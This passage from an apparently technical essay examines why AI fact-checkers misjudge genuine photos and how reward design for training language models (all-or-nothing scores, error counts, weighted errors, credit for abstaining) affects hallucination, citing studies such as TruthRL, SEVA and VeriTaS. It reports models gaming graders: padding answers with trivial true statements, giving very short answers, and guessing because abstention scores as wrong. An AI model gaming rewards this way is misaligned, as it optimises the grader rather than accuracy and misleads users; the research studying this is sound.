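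Only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data were about whether an image, video or recording was authentic, while almost 90% were about whether a claim was true. This is compatible with the Google survey, in which about 80% of recent fact-checked claims depended on media, because the two studies measured different things. If someone asks "is this true?" under the miscaptioned flood photo, the Google raters would count the claim as dependent on an image, while Wack and Warren could count it as a dispute about a claim.

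The "media authenticity" category also merges disputes over whether an item is real, AI-generated, doctored or presented in the wrong context. The published shares therefore can't show how often Grok called a real photo fabricated, even within the 5% that fall into this category.

Users who wrongly doubt a genuine photo also get little help from X's Community Notes. Contributors may write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear under the post, so X displayed none of the 2,981 that contributors had written about 1,557 of the posts in the study. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% versus 50.0%). X says it plans to make them eligible for display, but a note confirming that a photo is genuine would need careful wording. "This photo is real" is true of the 2016 flood picture, but under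 a post that names the wrong town, it could seem to endorse the caption.

### Four possible explanations

A failed image search is the best-supported explanation for some of these mistakes. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test apparently described a photo in words and searched for that description instead of looking for a matching image. One confused a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco with one shelled in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. Braun and colleagues measured how DEFAME performed with individual tools removed. Its accuracy on VERITE fell from 83.9% to 73.7% without reverse image search, but only to 81.8% without ordinary web search.

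Finding a match doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Google Lens is an image search tool, yet Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes AI summaries that misled users about at least ten clips. A detector for AI-made images can't replace the search either, because such detectors perform poorly when an image is authentic but its context is misleading, as *Fact or Fake?* (2026) notes.

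Some errors also happen after the search. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 79% of true situations from the picture alone but only 51% once it could search, perhaps because it treated a lack of evidence as disproof, as GPT-5 did with the Gaza photo. Wang and colleagues then trained it on examples of good investigations and on corrections to its own investigations, after which it accepted 80% with the same tools. The tools were therefore not the main obstacle, but the training covered both searching and judging the results, so either could explain the improvement.

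Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used text claims to separate search errors from judgement errors more cleanly. They gave a model a small set of passages containing the evidence it needed. The system still labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence when they were clearly true or false, and the model had received all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model didn't commit to a verdict, and in the other 18 the system's checking rules overturned its verdict. When the researchers replaced the small set with full collections of sources, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Since search and judgement can both fail, a wrong verdict about a photo doesn't show which one did.

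AI fact-checkers may also reject genuine content because it shows events that happened after their training data ended. GPT-4o rejected a genuine picture of Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, being moved into a car after he was shot in May 2024, because it had no evidence of the shooting. DEFAME found news reports and accepted the picture. Without tools, GPT-4o got 62.1% right on AVeriTeC, an established collection of text claims, but 35.2% on claims published after its training data ended. With DEFAME's tools, it scored 70.5% and 69.7%, which nearly removed the difference. Almost half of the newer claims included images, so their date may not explain the whole of the original difference.

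The Tow Center's photo of Pope Leo is harder to interpret. Most of the chatbots misidentified him as an earlier pope. Their training data may have ended before his election in May 2025, or it may have included too few pictures of him compared with Pope Francis, as CJR suggests.

A model might also assume that anything a user questions is probably false. The effect of such an assumption, or prior, follows from Bayes' rule:

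odds that a post is false, after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of that evidence if the post is false ÷ chance of it if the post is true)

Suppose a search turns up evidence that is four times as likely for a true post as for a false one. A model that assumes 90% of questioned posts are false starts with odds of 9 to 1 that this post is false. The evidence reduces those odds to 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance, so the model still answers "false". A model that starts at 50% would end with a 20% chance that the post is false and answer "true".

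A model could learn the first assumption from fact-checks. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the relevant verdicts in the FACTors collection are "true". But Grok's nearly even split makes such a strong prior unlikely, at least for Grok and for the mostly textual disputes in that study. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits the explanation better in one test, by Wang and colleagues, because it rejected most true situations. In Full Fact's test, however, the same model accepted a fake picture of the Earth from a moon crater as real and a gas explosion in Russia as a fire in Belfast. Its tendency to reject content apparently depends on the material or the wording of the question.

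The last explanation is that training on merged labels teaches models to treat "false" as "fabricated". In the invented collection of 100 "false" posts, a model that did this would wrongly dismiss 60 genuine items. Rothermel and colleagues' finding that many models lean towards rating media as compromised is consistent with this explanation. Full Fact's list fits it less well, because only one of the eleven errors about genuine material before publication was a claim that the material was AI-generated. In the other ten, the chatbots accepted the material as real but got its origin wrong.

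None of these studies can confirm or rule out an effect of merged labels, because none changed only the labels. Braun and colleagues changed the tools, Wang and colleagues changed the tools and the training, and Pavlíček and colleagues changed the available evidence. The Tow Center and Full Fact tested finished products, in which all four causes could operate at once. To isolate the labels' effect, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same posts, one with "false" for every error and the other with separate labels for miscaptioned and fabricated items. They could then test both copies on new genuine and fake photographs and compare how often each classified a genuine one as fake.

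## What does a reward that treats all errors alike teach a model?

It is unknown whether merged labels in training data teach a model to mistake old photos for fakes. The effects of merging errors in a reward are easier to work out, because the scoring rule determines which answers training will favour. If two answers get the same reward, training does not favour one over the other.

### Three ways to score one answer

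Take the four-sentence answer about the 2016 flood, which gives the year, the death toll, the inquiry's finding about the dam and the service that evacuated the old town. An all-or-nothing reward gives it 1 if every claim is right and 0 otherwise. If an answer makes n independent claims, each with a probability p of being right, then:

average reward = pⁿ

If each claim has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the average reward is 0.66 for a response with four claims, 0.35 for ten and 0.12 for twenty. Each uncertain claim lowers the average reward, which should teach a model to leave such claims out.

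One more claim lowers the average reward by an amount that depends on the rest of the answer, though. If the answer earns R on average, adding a claim with a probability q of being right lowers that by R × (1 − q). A claim with an even chance of being right lowers the average by 0.33 in the four-claim answer but only 0.06 in the twenty-claim one. If the answer already contains an error, such as a wrong year, R is 0, and further inventions, such as an imaginary rescue league, don't lower the reward.

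A model can rarely determine for certain that it has already made a mistake, so the expected penalty for another one seldom falls to zero. But that penalty is lowest in long answers about subjects on which the model is unreliable, and GPT-4o invented a larger share of its citations on less-studied disorders.

A reward that counts errors closes this gap. If each error costs 0.25, the rescue league costs 0.25 whether or not the year is right. But the wrong year costs 0.25 too. To treat them differently, the reward needs a separate weight for each kind of error, for example:

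reward = 1 − (0.1 × wrong details + 0.2 × exaggerations + 0.2 × misreported sources + 0.5 × inventions)

Each term counts the errors of one kind. The weights are arbitrary, except that one error of each kind adds up to 1.

| Errors in the flood answer | All-or-nothing | Error count | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong year | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Four hundred deaths instead of forty | 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
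| Inquiry misreported | 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Invented rescue league | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Wrong year and four hundred deaths | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Wrong year and invented rescue league | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All four errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training can favour a different answer when the reward gives errors separate weights instead of counting them. The answer with only the invented league scores 0.75 by count, while the one with a wrong year and an inflated death toll scores 0.5. With separate weights, the scores become 0.5 and 0.7, so training favours the second answer.

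Separate weights also have drawbacks. Somebody has to decide that an invention is five times as bad as a wrong date, and the reward penalizes a wrong death toll of forty-one as much as one of four hundred unless it also measures the size of the error. If the penalty for a wrong year is only 0.1, a model has little incentive to leave out a year it isn't sure of.

A grader can only penalise errors it notices, so two kinds of error with the same set penalty can still receive different penalties on average. Suppose the penalty for any bad citation is 0.25, and the grader catches 90% of made-up papers but only 30% of real papers that the answer misreports. The average penalty is then 0.225 for a made-up paper and 0.075 for a misreported one. Training would push the model away from inventing papers and towards misreporting real ones, even though the rule treats both alike.

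### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Many graders also give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this encourages models to guess. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proves more generally that abstaining is never the best strategy when the only scores are 0 and 1, abstaining always scores 0, and at least one possible answer scores 1. This holds however unsure the model is about which answer will score 1.

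That version also reviewed the tests on popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Newer tests penalise wrong guesses, as AA-Omniscience does with its net score.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer of the two, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

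In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, Vempala (2025) proposes giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If the penalty for an error is k points, a guess with a probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, so guessing beats expressing uncertainty only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 only above 75%. A developer could therefore set a different threshold for each kind of error, for example by deducting 1 point for a wrong year and 3 for an organisation that doesn't exist.

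Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a three-way reward of this sort with a single penalty. They used GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training compares them:

advantage = (reward for this answer − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains two answers, a wrong one and an "I don't know". If both score −1, both have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so "I don't know" has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

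The researchers trained two small models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had documents to consult:

| Reward in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| +1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| +1 right, 0 for "I don't know", −1 wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

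Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. The extra caution was mostly well placed. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time.

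The exact score for abstaining mattered less than scoring it differently from errors. On the main question set, the model was wrong 26.9% of the time when "I don't know" scored −0.5, 19.4% when it scored 0 and 15.8% when it scored +0.5. At +0.5, the model declined a third of the questions, and right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%.

A more elaborate version of the reward did slightly worse. It gave full marks for "I don't know" on questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Wei and colleagues suggest that the list of those questions went out of date as the model learned.

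The experiment is strong evidence that a model's behaviour changes when a reward separates two outcomes it used to merge, because the two versions differed only in the reward for "I don't know". It provides less evidence about different kinds of error, because the reward still subtracted one point for each error, whether it was a wrong year, a misreported study or an invented organisation.

### What working graders merge

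*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions for a grader that scores both long and short answers. The grader checks an answer for contradictions with passages from web pages on the subject. The instructions list numerical, categorical, causal, timeline and attribution errors, along with direct contradictions. Any one of these makes the score 0, and an answer without contradictions scores 1. The grader also has to explain which contradiction it found, but the reward uses only the score.

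Under these rules, the wrong year, the inflated death toll and the misreported inquiry would all score 0 if the passages covered them. The claim that a rescue league evacuated the old town would also score 0 if a passage credited the fire brigade. But information that is absent from the passages and doesn't contradict them scores 1. If the answer credited the fire brigade and added that a rescue league had handed out blankets, the invention would probably not lower the score. This grader can therefore score an invented event higher than a real one with the wrong date.

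The reward also doesn't penalize omissions. An answer that said engineers had opened the dam, without saying why, would score 1. That matters because models can learn to mislead with true statements, as the small models in the simulated shop did.

"Binary" therefore means different things in different papers. The two-way reward in TruthRL merges "I don't know" with errors, while the one by Chen and colleagues merges it with correct answers:

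| Answer | TruthRL, two scores | TruthRL, three scores | Contradiction check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong year that a source contradicts | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Invented name that a source contradicts | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Invented name that no source contradicts | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Developers also use reward models, which are language models that learn to score answers by comparing pairs. In each pair, a person or a program has marked one answer as better. The usual training formula turns two scores into a probability:

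chance that answer A is better = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

When a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Because scores can take any value, the model could learn to rank an answer that invents a league below one that gets a year wrong, without anyone setting a weight for each kind of error. It would need training pairs in which both answers are wrong and one is worse.

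The factuality section of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of reward models, has 475 questions. A reward model passes a question if it scores the one accurate answer above three inaccurate ones, regardless of how it ranks those three. Some of the inaccurate answers come from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Two other models judged each answer "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed. The best result among the leading models was 87.2%, against 25% for guessing.

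A separate part of the test covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, Malik and colleagues also check that a model doesn't strongly prefer one right answer to another. They don't check how it ranks wrong answers against each other, so a reward model that prefers a fabrication to a small error in a date can still get a perfect score.

### When coarse rewards win, and when they lose

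Chen and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing reward worked better than several finer ones when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on real users' questions. One version used the contradiction check, and another used VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score for general helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
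|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing contradiction check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

When a model is scored by the share of its claims that are supported, it can raise its score by adding trivial true statements. The flood answer with one error in four claims scores 0.75, but adding sixteen such statements raises that to 0.95. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on VeriScore drifted towards irrelevant or very general statements. An all-or-nothing score doesn't reward this padding, because the original error still makes the score 0. The all-or-nothing check was also two to four times as fast as verifying claims one by one.

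The all-or-nothing reward could also be gamed, because a very short answer contains little to contradict. Models gave such answers when the researchers set too weak a penalty for drifting from the original model. A stronger penalty restored the longer answers.

The results also ease the worry that a model will invent more claims when extra errors carry no extra penalty. In biographies written by the model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. Most of the biographies presumably still contained an error, so removing other errors would often not have raised the reward. Perhaps a model that learns to leave out doubtful claims because this sometimes makes an answer error-free also does so when other errors remain.

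The evaluation checked whether evidence supported each claim, so it could catch inventions that no source contradicted. The overall drop in errors suggests that the grader's benefits outweighed its leniency towards these inventions. But the researchers didn't sort the remaining errors by kind, so the five wrong claims per biography could be mostly wrong dates or mostly inventions.

The evidence is weaker that the all-or-nothing score itself caused the improvement. One of the less successful alternatives was also binary, giving 1 if VeriScore passed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Two others used a scale, either the share of claims that no source contradicted or a rating from 0 to 10. All three made the model less helpful. The successful version, unlike VeriScore, judged the whole answer at once and looked for contradictions instead of support. Training with it also typically ran for 2,000 steps, whereas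 the researchers stopped training with VeriScore at 1,000 to limit the damage to other abilities.

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, found the opposite for questions about financial data. Their grader splits an answer into units, each with a company or other entity, a measure, a value and a date. It checks every unit against the documents supplied and counts the wrong ones:

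accuracy reward = e^(−decay rate × number of wrong units)

The error count stops at a fixed limit. With a decay rate of 0.5 and a limit of three, chosen here for illustration, the reward falls from 1 to 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. Each error lowers the reward less than the one before, and a fourth doesn't lower it at all. Half of the total reward depends on accuracy, and the other half on including at least as many units as the original model did, which discourages very short answers.

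In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly reported a company's earnings per share as 70.86 yuan but dated the figure 15 May instead of 31 March 2025. This is much like putting a false caption on a genuine photo. The reward penalizes this error exactly as much as an invented number.

Training with the error count raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy score from 86.5 to 89.5 on one set of questions and from 90.2 to 93.3 on another. On the second set, it also led to consistently higher scores than training with a reward of 1 for an error-free answer and 0 for any other. Yin and colleagues show that comparison only in a graph, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

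The two studies don't really conflict. A model can lower its error percentage by adding true statements, but not its error count. The financial model was also given the relevant documents and only needed to report them correctly, whereas Chen and colleagues' model answered from memory. Neither result shows that rewards should in general be coarse or fine.

Of the errors left after the financial training, 55% were missing dates or times, 28% were wrong dates or times, and 17% were wrong numbers. More than four-fifths therefore concerned time, but the reward only counted errors and could not give extra weight to errors about time.

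### A reward for naming the kind of error

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, came closer to rewarding a distinction between kinds. They trained a small model to check whether a source document supports a claim. If it doesn't, the model has to choose one of six types of error and suggest a correction. Applied to the flood, the types would be:

- **numerical exaggeration**: four hundred deaths instead of forty (the type also covers figures that are too low);
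- **negation flip**: the inquiry found that engineers had not opened the dam;
- **scope inflation**: the whole region was under water, when the source describes one town;
- **temporal shift**: the flood struck in 2017;
- **entity substitution**: the army evacuated the old town, when the fire brigade did;
- **fabrication**: a rescue league sent boats, which the source never mentions.

The model also matches parts of the claim to parts of the source, explains its reasoning step by step and states how confident it is. It first learned this format from 4,992 examples that GPT-4o-mini had annotated. Yuan and colleagues then used GRPO to train it further, comparing eight answers at a time.

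With a reward of 1 for the right verdict in a valid format and 0 otherwise, 350 steps of training produced essentially no improvement. A reward with several parts worked better:

reward = 0.10 × format + 0.30 × evidence + 0.30 × reasoning + 0.15 × verdict + 0.15 × diagnosis

The model could also gain up to 0.15 for confidence in a right verdict and lose up to 0.10 for confidence in a wrong one. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, on ClearFacts, a test of 1,590 claims.

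| Verifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| SEVA before reinforcement learning | 64.9 |
| SEVA with the all-or-nothing reward | Below 65 |
| SEVA with the multi-part reward | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked for the same detailed output | 69.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B, trained to say only yes or no | 81.2 |

MiniCheck-7B is more than twice SEVA's size and was trained on 57,000 yes-or-no labels, more than eleven times as many examples as SEVA. So its lead doesn't show that detailed output harms accuracy. But someone who needs only a verdict would do better with MiniCheck-7B.

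Yuan and colleagues argue that training stalled because most answers in a group scored 0, so the scores differed too little for the model to learn from them. Their own figures make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. About 37% of the answers scored 1 at the start. If these successes were independent, as their argument assumes, all eight answers would get the same score in only about 2.5% of groups. The explanation could still work if the model got some questions right every time and others wrong every time, but the paper doesn't show that it did.

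The diagnosis part of the reward doesn't check whether the model named the right type of error. If the source doesn't support the claim, the model gets 0.6 for naming any of the six types and 0.4 for a correction at least ten characters long. Calling a wrong year a fabrication gets the same reward as calling it a temporal shift. Any ability the model has to distinguish the types must come mostly from the earlier examples, because this reward can't teach it.

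The evidence and reasoning parts similarly check that the model has filled in the required fields, used permitted labels and written enough text, but not that the quoted passage or the explanation is correct. Together with format, they make up 70% of the main reward. The reported rise in "alignment quality" from 0.917 to 0.997 shows that the model learned to fill in the form. This is useful for software that reads the form, but it is weak evidence that the model got better at checking.

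The model labeled 298 of the 812 ClearFacts claims it rejected (36.7%) as "fabrication", more than any other error type. Scope inflation came next at 23.0%, and temporal shift was last at 5.7%. The researchers describe "fabrication" as the model's default when it is unsure. The reward doesn't discourage this because any error type earns full marks on an unsupported claim, so having a separate label for fabrication is not enough to stop a model from overusing it.

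After training with the multi-part reward, the model also rejected claims more readily. It missed fewer unsupported claims (25.4%, down from 38.5%) but wrongly rejected more supported ones (35.9%, up from 31.8%). In one case, it rejected "reduce emissions" as scope inflation because the source text referred to lowering "greenhouse gas output".

Yuan and colleagues also used the six types to choose training examples for a larger version of SEVA. They measured its accuracy on each type and generated more examples of the types it handled badly. For instance, its accuracy started at 42% on entity substitution and 78% on fabrication, so they generated about three times as many examples of entity substitution. After four rounds, the model had gained 14.9 points on one test of AI-written errors and lost 12.4 on TruthfulQA, and its average over four tests had risen by only 0.9. The researchers didn't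 compare this with training on the same number of randomly chosen examples, so the experiment can't show whether knowing the types helped.

### Finer in amount, in location or in kind

Some rewards are finer than "right or wrong". VeriScore and the financial reward measure how much of an answer is wrong, and others show where the error is, for example by scoring each sentence. A reward that distinguished kinds of error would treat a wrong date differently from an invention, even if each answer had one error in the same place.

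Researchers have often changed more than one feature of the feedback at once. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argued that a single score carries too little information about a long text, and that people struggle to compare two texts with different mixtures of faults. It instead collected feedback on the type and location of each error. If a model improves after such training, either the information about type or the information about location could be the reason.

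In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) built reward models that treat faithfulness and correctness separately in answers based on documents from a search engine. Human annotators first marked whether each sentence agreed with the documents, then whether it was true. A sentence can fail either test alone. For example, a chatbot can misreport a paper about floods and still be right about floods.

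Ma and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, and an answer stating that George Orwell wrote it that year. He wrote it in 1948, so the answer is wrong although the document is right. They warn that a bare negative reward might teach a model to distrust the document, though they didn't test whether this happens. Distrusting the document would be the same mistake as deciding a photo is fake because its caption is false.

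The table shows how well each version found the false sentences and how often it identified the worst of several answers to a question. F1 here ranges from 0 to 1.

| What the reward model learned from | F1 on false sentences | Worst answer found |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| A true-or-false label for each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| The same, plus agreement with the documents | 0.324 | 34.8% |
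| The same, plus a written explanation linking the two | 0.338 | 36.4% |

Scoring each sentence separately brought the largest gain in F1. Some of that gain was inevitable, because the version that scored the whole answer had to give every sentence the same score. Adding a label for whether a sentence agreed with the documents made almost no difference until the model also learned to explain how that label related to whether the sentence was true. The explanations could have helped for other reasons, so this is modest evidence for separating the two kinds of failure.

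Ma and colleagues then used their best reward model to train a second model that answers questions. Combined with a reward for usefulness, the reward model's score for truth raised the number of wholly correct answers from 48 to 59 on a test of 94 difficult questions. But that score was all the second model received from the reward model, and it merged misreading a source with being wrong about the world, even though the distinction had helped to train the reward model.

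None of these experiments varied the penalty for each kind of error while keeping everything else the same. A clean test would compare a reward that penalizes all errors equally with one that penalizes inventions more. Both would need the same average penalty at the start. Otherwise, a fall in inventions might only show that harsher penalties make a model more cautious. The grader would also have to identify each kind of error correctly, which SEVA's reward never required.

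## Can the kinds of error be scored separately, and does it help?

A grader can penalise a fabrication more than a wrong date only if it can tell the two apart. Three collections from 2026 record the kind of error as well as the verdict, and people applied some of these distinctions consistently. It is much less clear whether the extra labels make a model better at judging claims, because none of the three teams compared separate labels with merged ones.

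### Four scores for one post

VeriTaS has the most complete set of separate scores. Rothermel and colleagues built its 25,000 claims from fact-checks by 104 organisations in 54 languages. Four language models read each fact-check and score up to four properties, in this order:

1. **Authenticity**: is the picture or video a genuine recording?
2. **Contextualisation**: does the claim present it correctly?
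3. **Veracity**: is the written claim true?
4. **Context coverage**: does the claim include what a reader needs to avoid a false impression?

Each score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the evidence doesn't settle the question. A score below −⅓ counts as negative and one above ⅓ as positive. The researchers average the four models' scores and discard a claim if the models differ by more than one point. If contextualisation or veracity is negative, the scoring stops.

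The overall score, called integrity, is the lowest of the contextualisation, veracity and context coverage scores. The table applies these rules to five of the flood posts, assuming full certainty.

| Post | Authenticity | Contextualisation | Veracity | Context coverage | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo, wrong town | 1 | −1 | Not scored | Not scored | −1 |
| AI-made street posing as a photo | −1 | −1 | Not scored | Not scored | −1 |
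| The same AI-made street, marked as AI-made; "forty people died" | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original photo, right town and date; "four hundred people died" | 1 | 1 | −1 | Not scored | −1 |
| Original photo, right town and date; "engineers opened the dam" (no reason given) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Integrity leaves out authenticity because it measures whether a claim is acceptable as presented. An AI-made picture labelled as such misleads nobody, so the third post deserves a good score. If someone passes the same picture off as a photograph, the deception lowers its contextualisation score.

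The headline score therefore merges the kinds of error again. A miscaptioned photo, a fabricated one, an inflated death toll and a misleading omission all get −1. VeriTaS also records which property lowered the score, but for both photos that property is contextualisation. Only the authenticity score separates the real photo from the fabricated one.

Stopping early saves work but loses information. Suppose the photo captioned with the wrong town accompanies a true report that the river burst its banks in that town this week. Scoring ends at the photo, so this post gets the same scores as one in which the flood is also made up.

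### Where people and the labels disagree

To check the automated labels, Rothermel and colleagues asked people to read the fact-checks and score the same properties in the same order. At least two people with a strong command of the language scored each claim. The table shows how often their judgement and the automated label fell into the same group (negative, uncertain or positive).

| Property | Judgements compared | Same group |
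|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 173 | 72.8% |
| Contextualisation | 173 | 91.3% |
| Veracity | 138 | 97.8% |
| Context coverage | 116 | 99.1% |
| Integrity | 204 | 97.5% |

Agreement was lowest on authenticity, the only property that separates the miscaptioned photo from the AI-made street. Some matches occur by chance, which kappa corrects for. If people and software both used the three groups as often as they appear in the published data, the agreement rates for authenticity and contextualisation would correspond to kappas of roughly 0.57 and 0.84.

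The 99.1% figure for context coverage is weak evidence of how well anyone can recognise a misleading omission. In the published data, about 98% of the claims that reached this step were judged complete, so a person who always answered "nothing is missing" would agree with the labels nearly every time.

The disagreements about authenticity were mostly mild. A complete reversal, from 1 to −1, is a difference of two points, or 4 when squared. The average squared difference was 0.285 over 173 judgements, so at most 12 of the 47 mismatches can have been complete reversals. In many of the others, one side was probably less certain.

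Some of the disagreement comes from cases where the meaning of "genuine" is unclear. A video of actors playing dead is an unaltered recording, so VeriTaS counts it as authentic, and the claim is supposed to say that the scene was staged. A screenshot of a fake picture is harder to classify. Rothermel and colleagues treat what appears on a screen as part of the real world, so a faithful screenshot is authentic even if it shows an AI-made flood. They admit that this can mislead when the claim is about the picture inside the screenshot. Film scenes, photographs of paintings and pictures overlaid with false text raise similar problems.

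Illustrative pictures caused errors in contextualisation. If a post about river levels includes a generic photo of rain, the right score is usually 0, since the post doesn't really claim anything about the photo. The models sometimes judged the written claim instead. The integrity score was often still right because the claim was false anyway. This helps to explain how the overall score could be more reliable than two of the scores beneath it.

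### Reading the label counts

The published data contain 12,019 judgements of authenticity and the same number of contextualisation.

| Property | Positive | Negative | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 5,769 | 3,659 | 2,591 |
| Contextualisation | 5,831 | 5,726 | 462 |
| Veracity | 12,610 | 6,539 | 129 |
| Context coverage | 12,446 | 192 | 4 |
| Integrity | 12,453 | 12,453 | 94 |

The 5,726 wrongly described items and the 3,659 fabricated ones overlap, since an AI-generated street scene presented as a photo counts as both. The two totals therefore can't be used to compare miscaptioned genuine content with fabrication. The number of wrongly described items that are genuine or of uncertain origin could be anywhere from 2,067, if every fabricated item also had a false description, to 5,726, if none did.

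The counts also don't reflect what people post online. Fact-checkers rarely examine acceptable claims, and only about 0.3% of the fact-checks yielded one. To balance the data, the researchers had language models rewrite false claims as correct ones while keeping the pictures, and these corrections make up roughly half of the benchmark. The corrected version of the wrong-town post would name the right town. For the AI-made street, it would say that AI made the picture, which changes the contextualisation score from negative to positive but leaves the authenticity score negative.

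This design is useful for teaching a model the distinction, because it includes both fabricated pictures with accurate descriptions and real pictures with false ones. However, the totals can't be used to estimate how common each error is.

### How models did on VeriTaS

Rothermel and colleagues tested models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, which were newer than the models' training data. The models had to predict only the integrity score. The error measure is the average squared difference from the reference, so an answer of 0 to everything would score about 1, and a complete reversal costs 4. Claims with good integrity are "intact" and the others "compromised". These are the results for five models, all older than the current flagships:

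| Model | Intact claims: no search | Compromised claims: no search | Intact claims: with search | Compromised claims: with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.18 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.21 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.06 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Without web search, all five models made larger errors on intact claims than on compromised ones, so they leaned towards "compromised". Search reduced this lean in three models and reversed it in Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4, which suggests the models were partly treating a lack of evidence as a sign that a claim was compromised. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the strongest lean of the five and also rejected most true situations in the picture test by Wang and colleagues.

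The lean does not show that models misclassify real photographs as fake. When a model wrongly rejects an accurate flood post, the error could concern the picture, the town or the death toll, and a single score does not show which. Researchers could use the reference data to separate these errors if they asked models for all four scores. They could then also test directly whether scoring each property separately makes the final verdict more accurate.

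### Twelve kinds of false picture

The picture test by Wang and colleagues comes from a larger collection, EviLens, with 3,114 images that show something true and 7,060 that show something false. Each false image has one main error type out of twelve, in three families:

- **Event and relation**: an invented action, an invented interaction, an impossible state, or a false official record such as a doctored scoreboard.
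- **Attribute and detail**: a wrong number, a substituted identity, a wrong spatial arrangement, or altered text or symbols.
- **Context**: a wrong time, a wrong place, one event presented as another, or a false source such as an imitation news page.

A picture of the flood with a sign naming the wrong town would contain an error of place. A picture of the mayor shaking hands with a minister who never visited would show an invented interaction. A picture in which the water gauge read twice the true level would contain a wrong number, which is the nearest thing to an exaggeration.

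These families don't separate genuine photographs from fabricated ones. The type describes what is wrong with the scene, regardless of how the image was made. AI generated 6,173 of the 7,060 false images. An AI-generated picture with the wrong town on a sign belongs to the context family, even though no real photograph was taken out of context. A model trained on these types could learn to recognise a wrong place or date, but it would need a separate label to learn whether a picture was real.

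The researchers made the twelve types almost equally common among the generated images, with 502 to 524 of each, so these counts don't show which errors people meet online. Two experts reviewed every image, and a third settled disagreements. They needed rules to separate similar types. For example, an altered number counts as a wrong number if its value is the main problem, but as a false official record if it changes an official result. Each image is labelled only with its main type, so any second error goes unrecorded.

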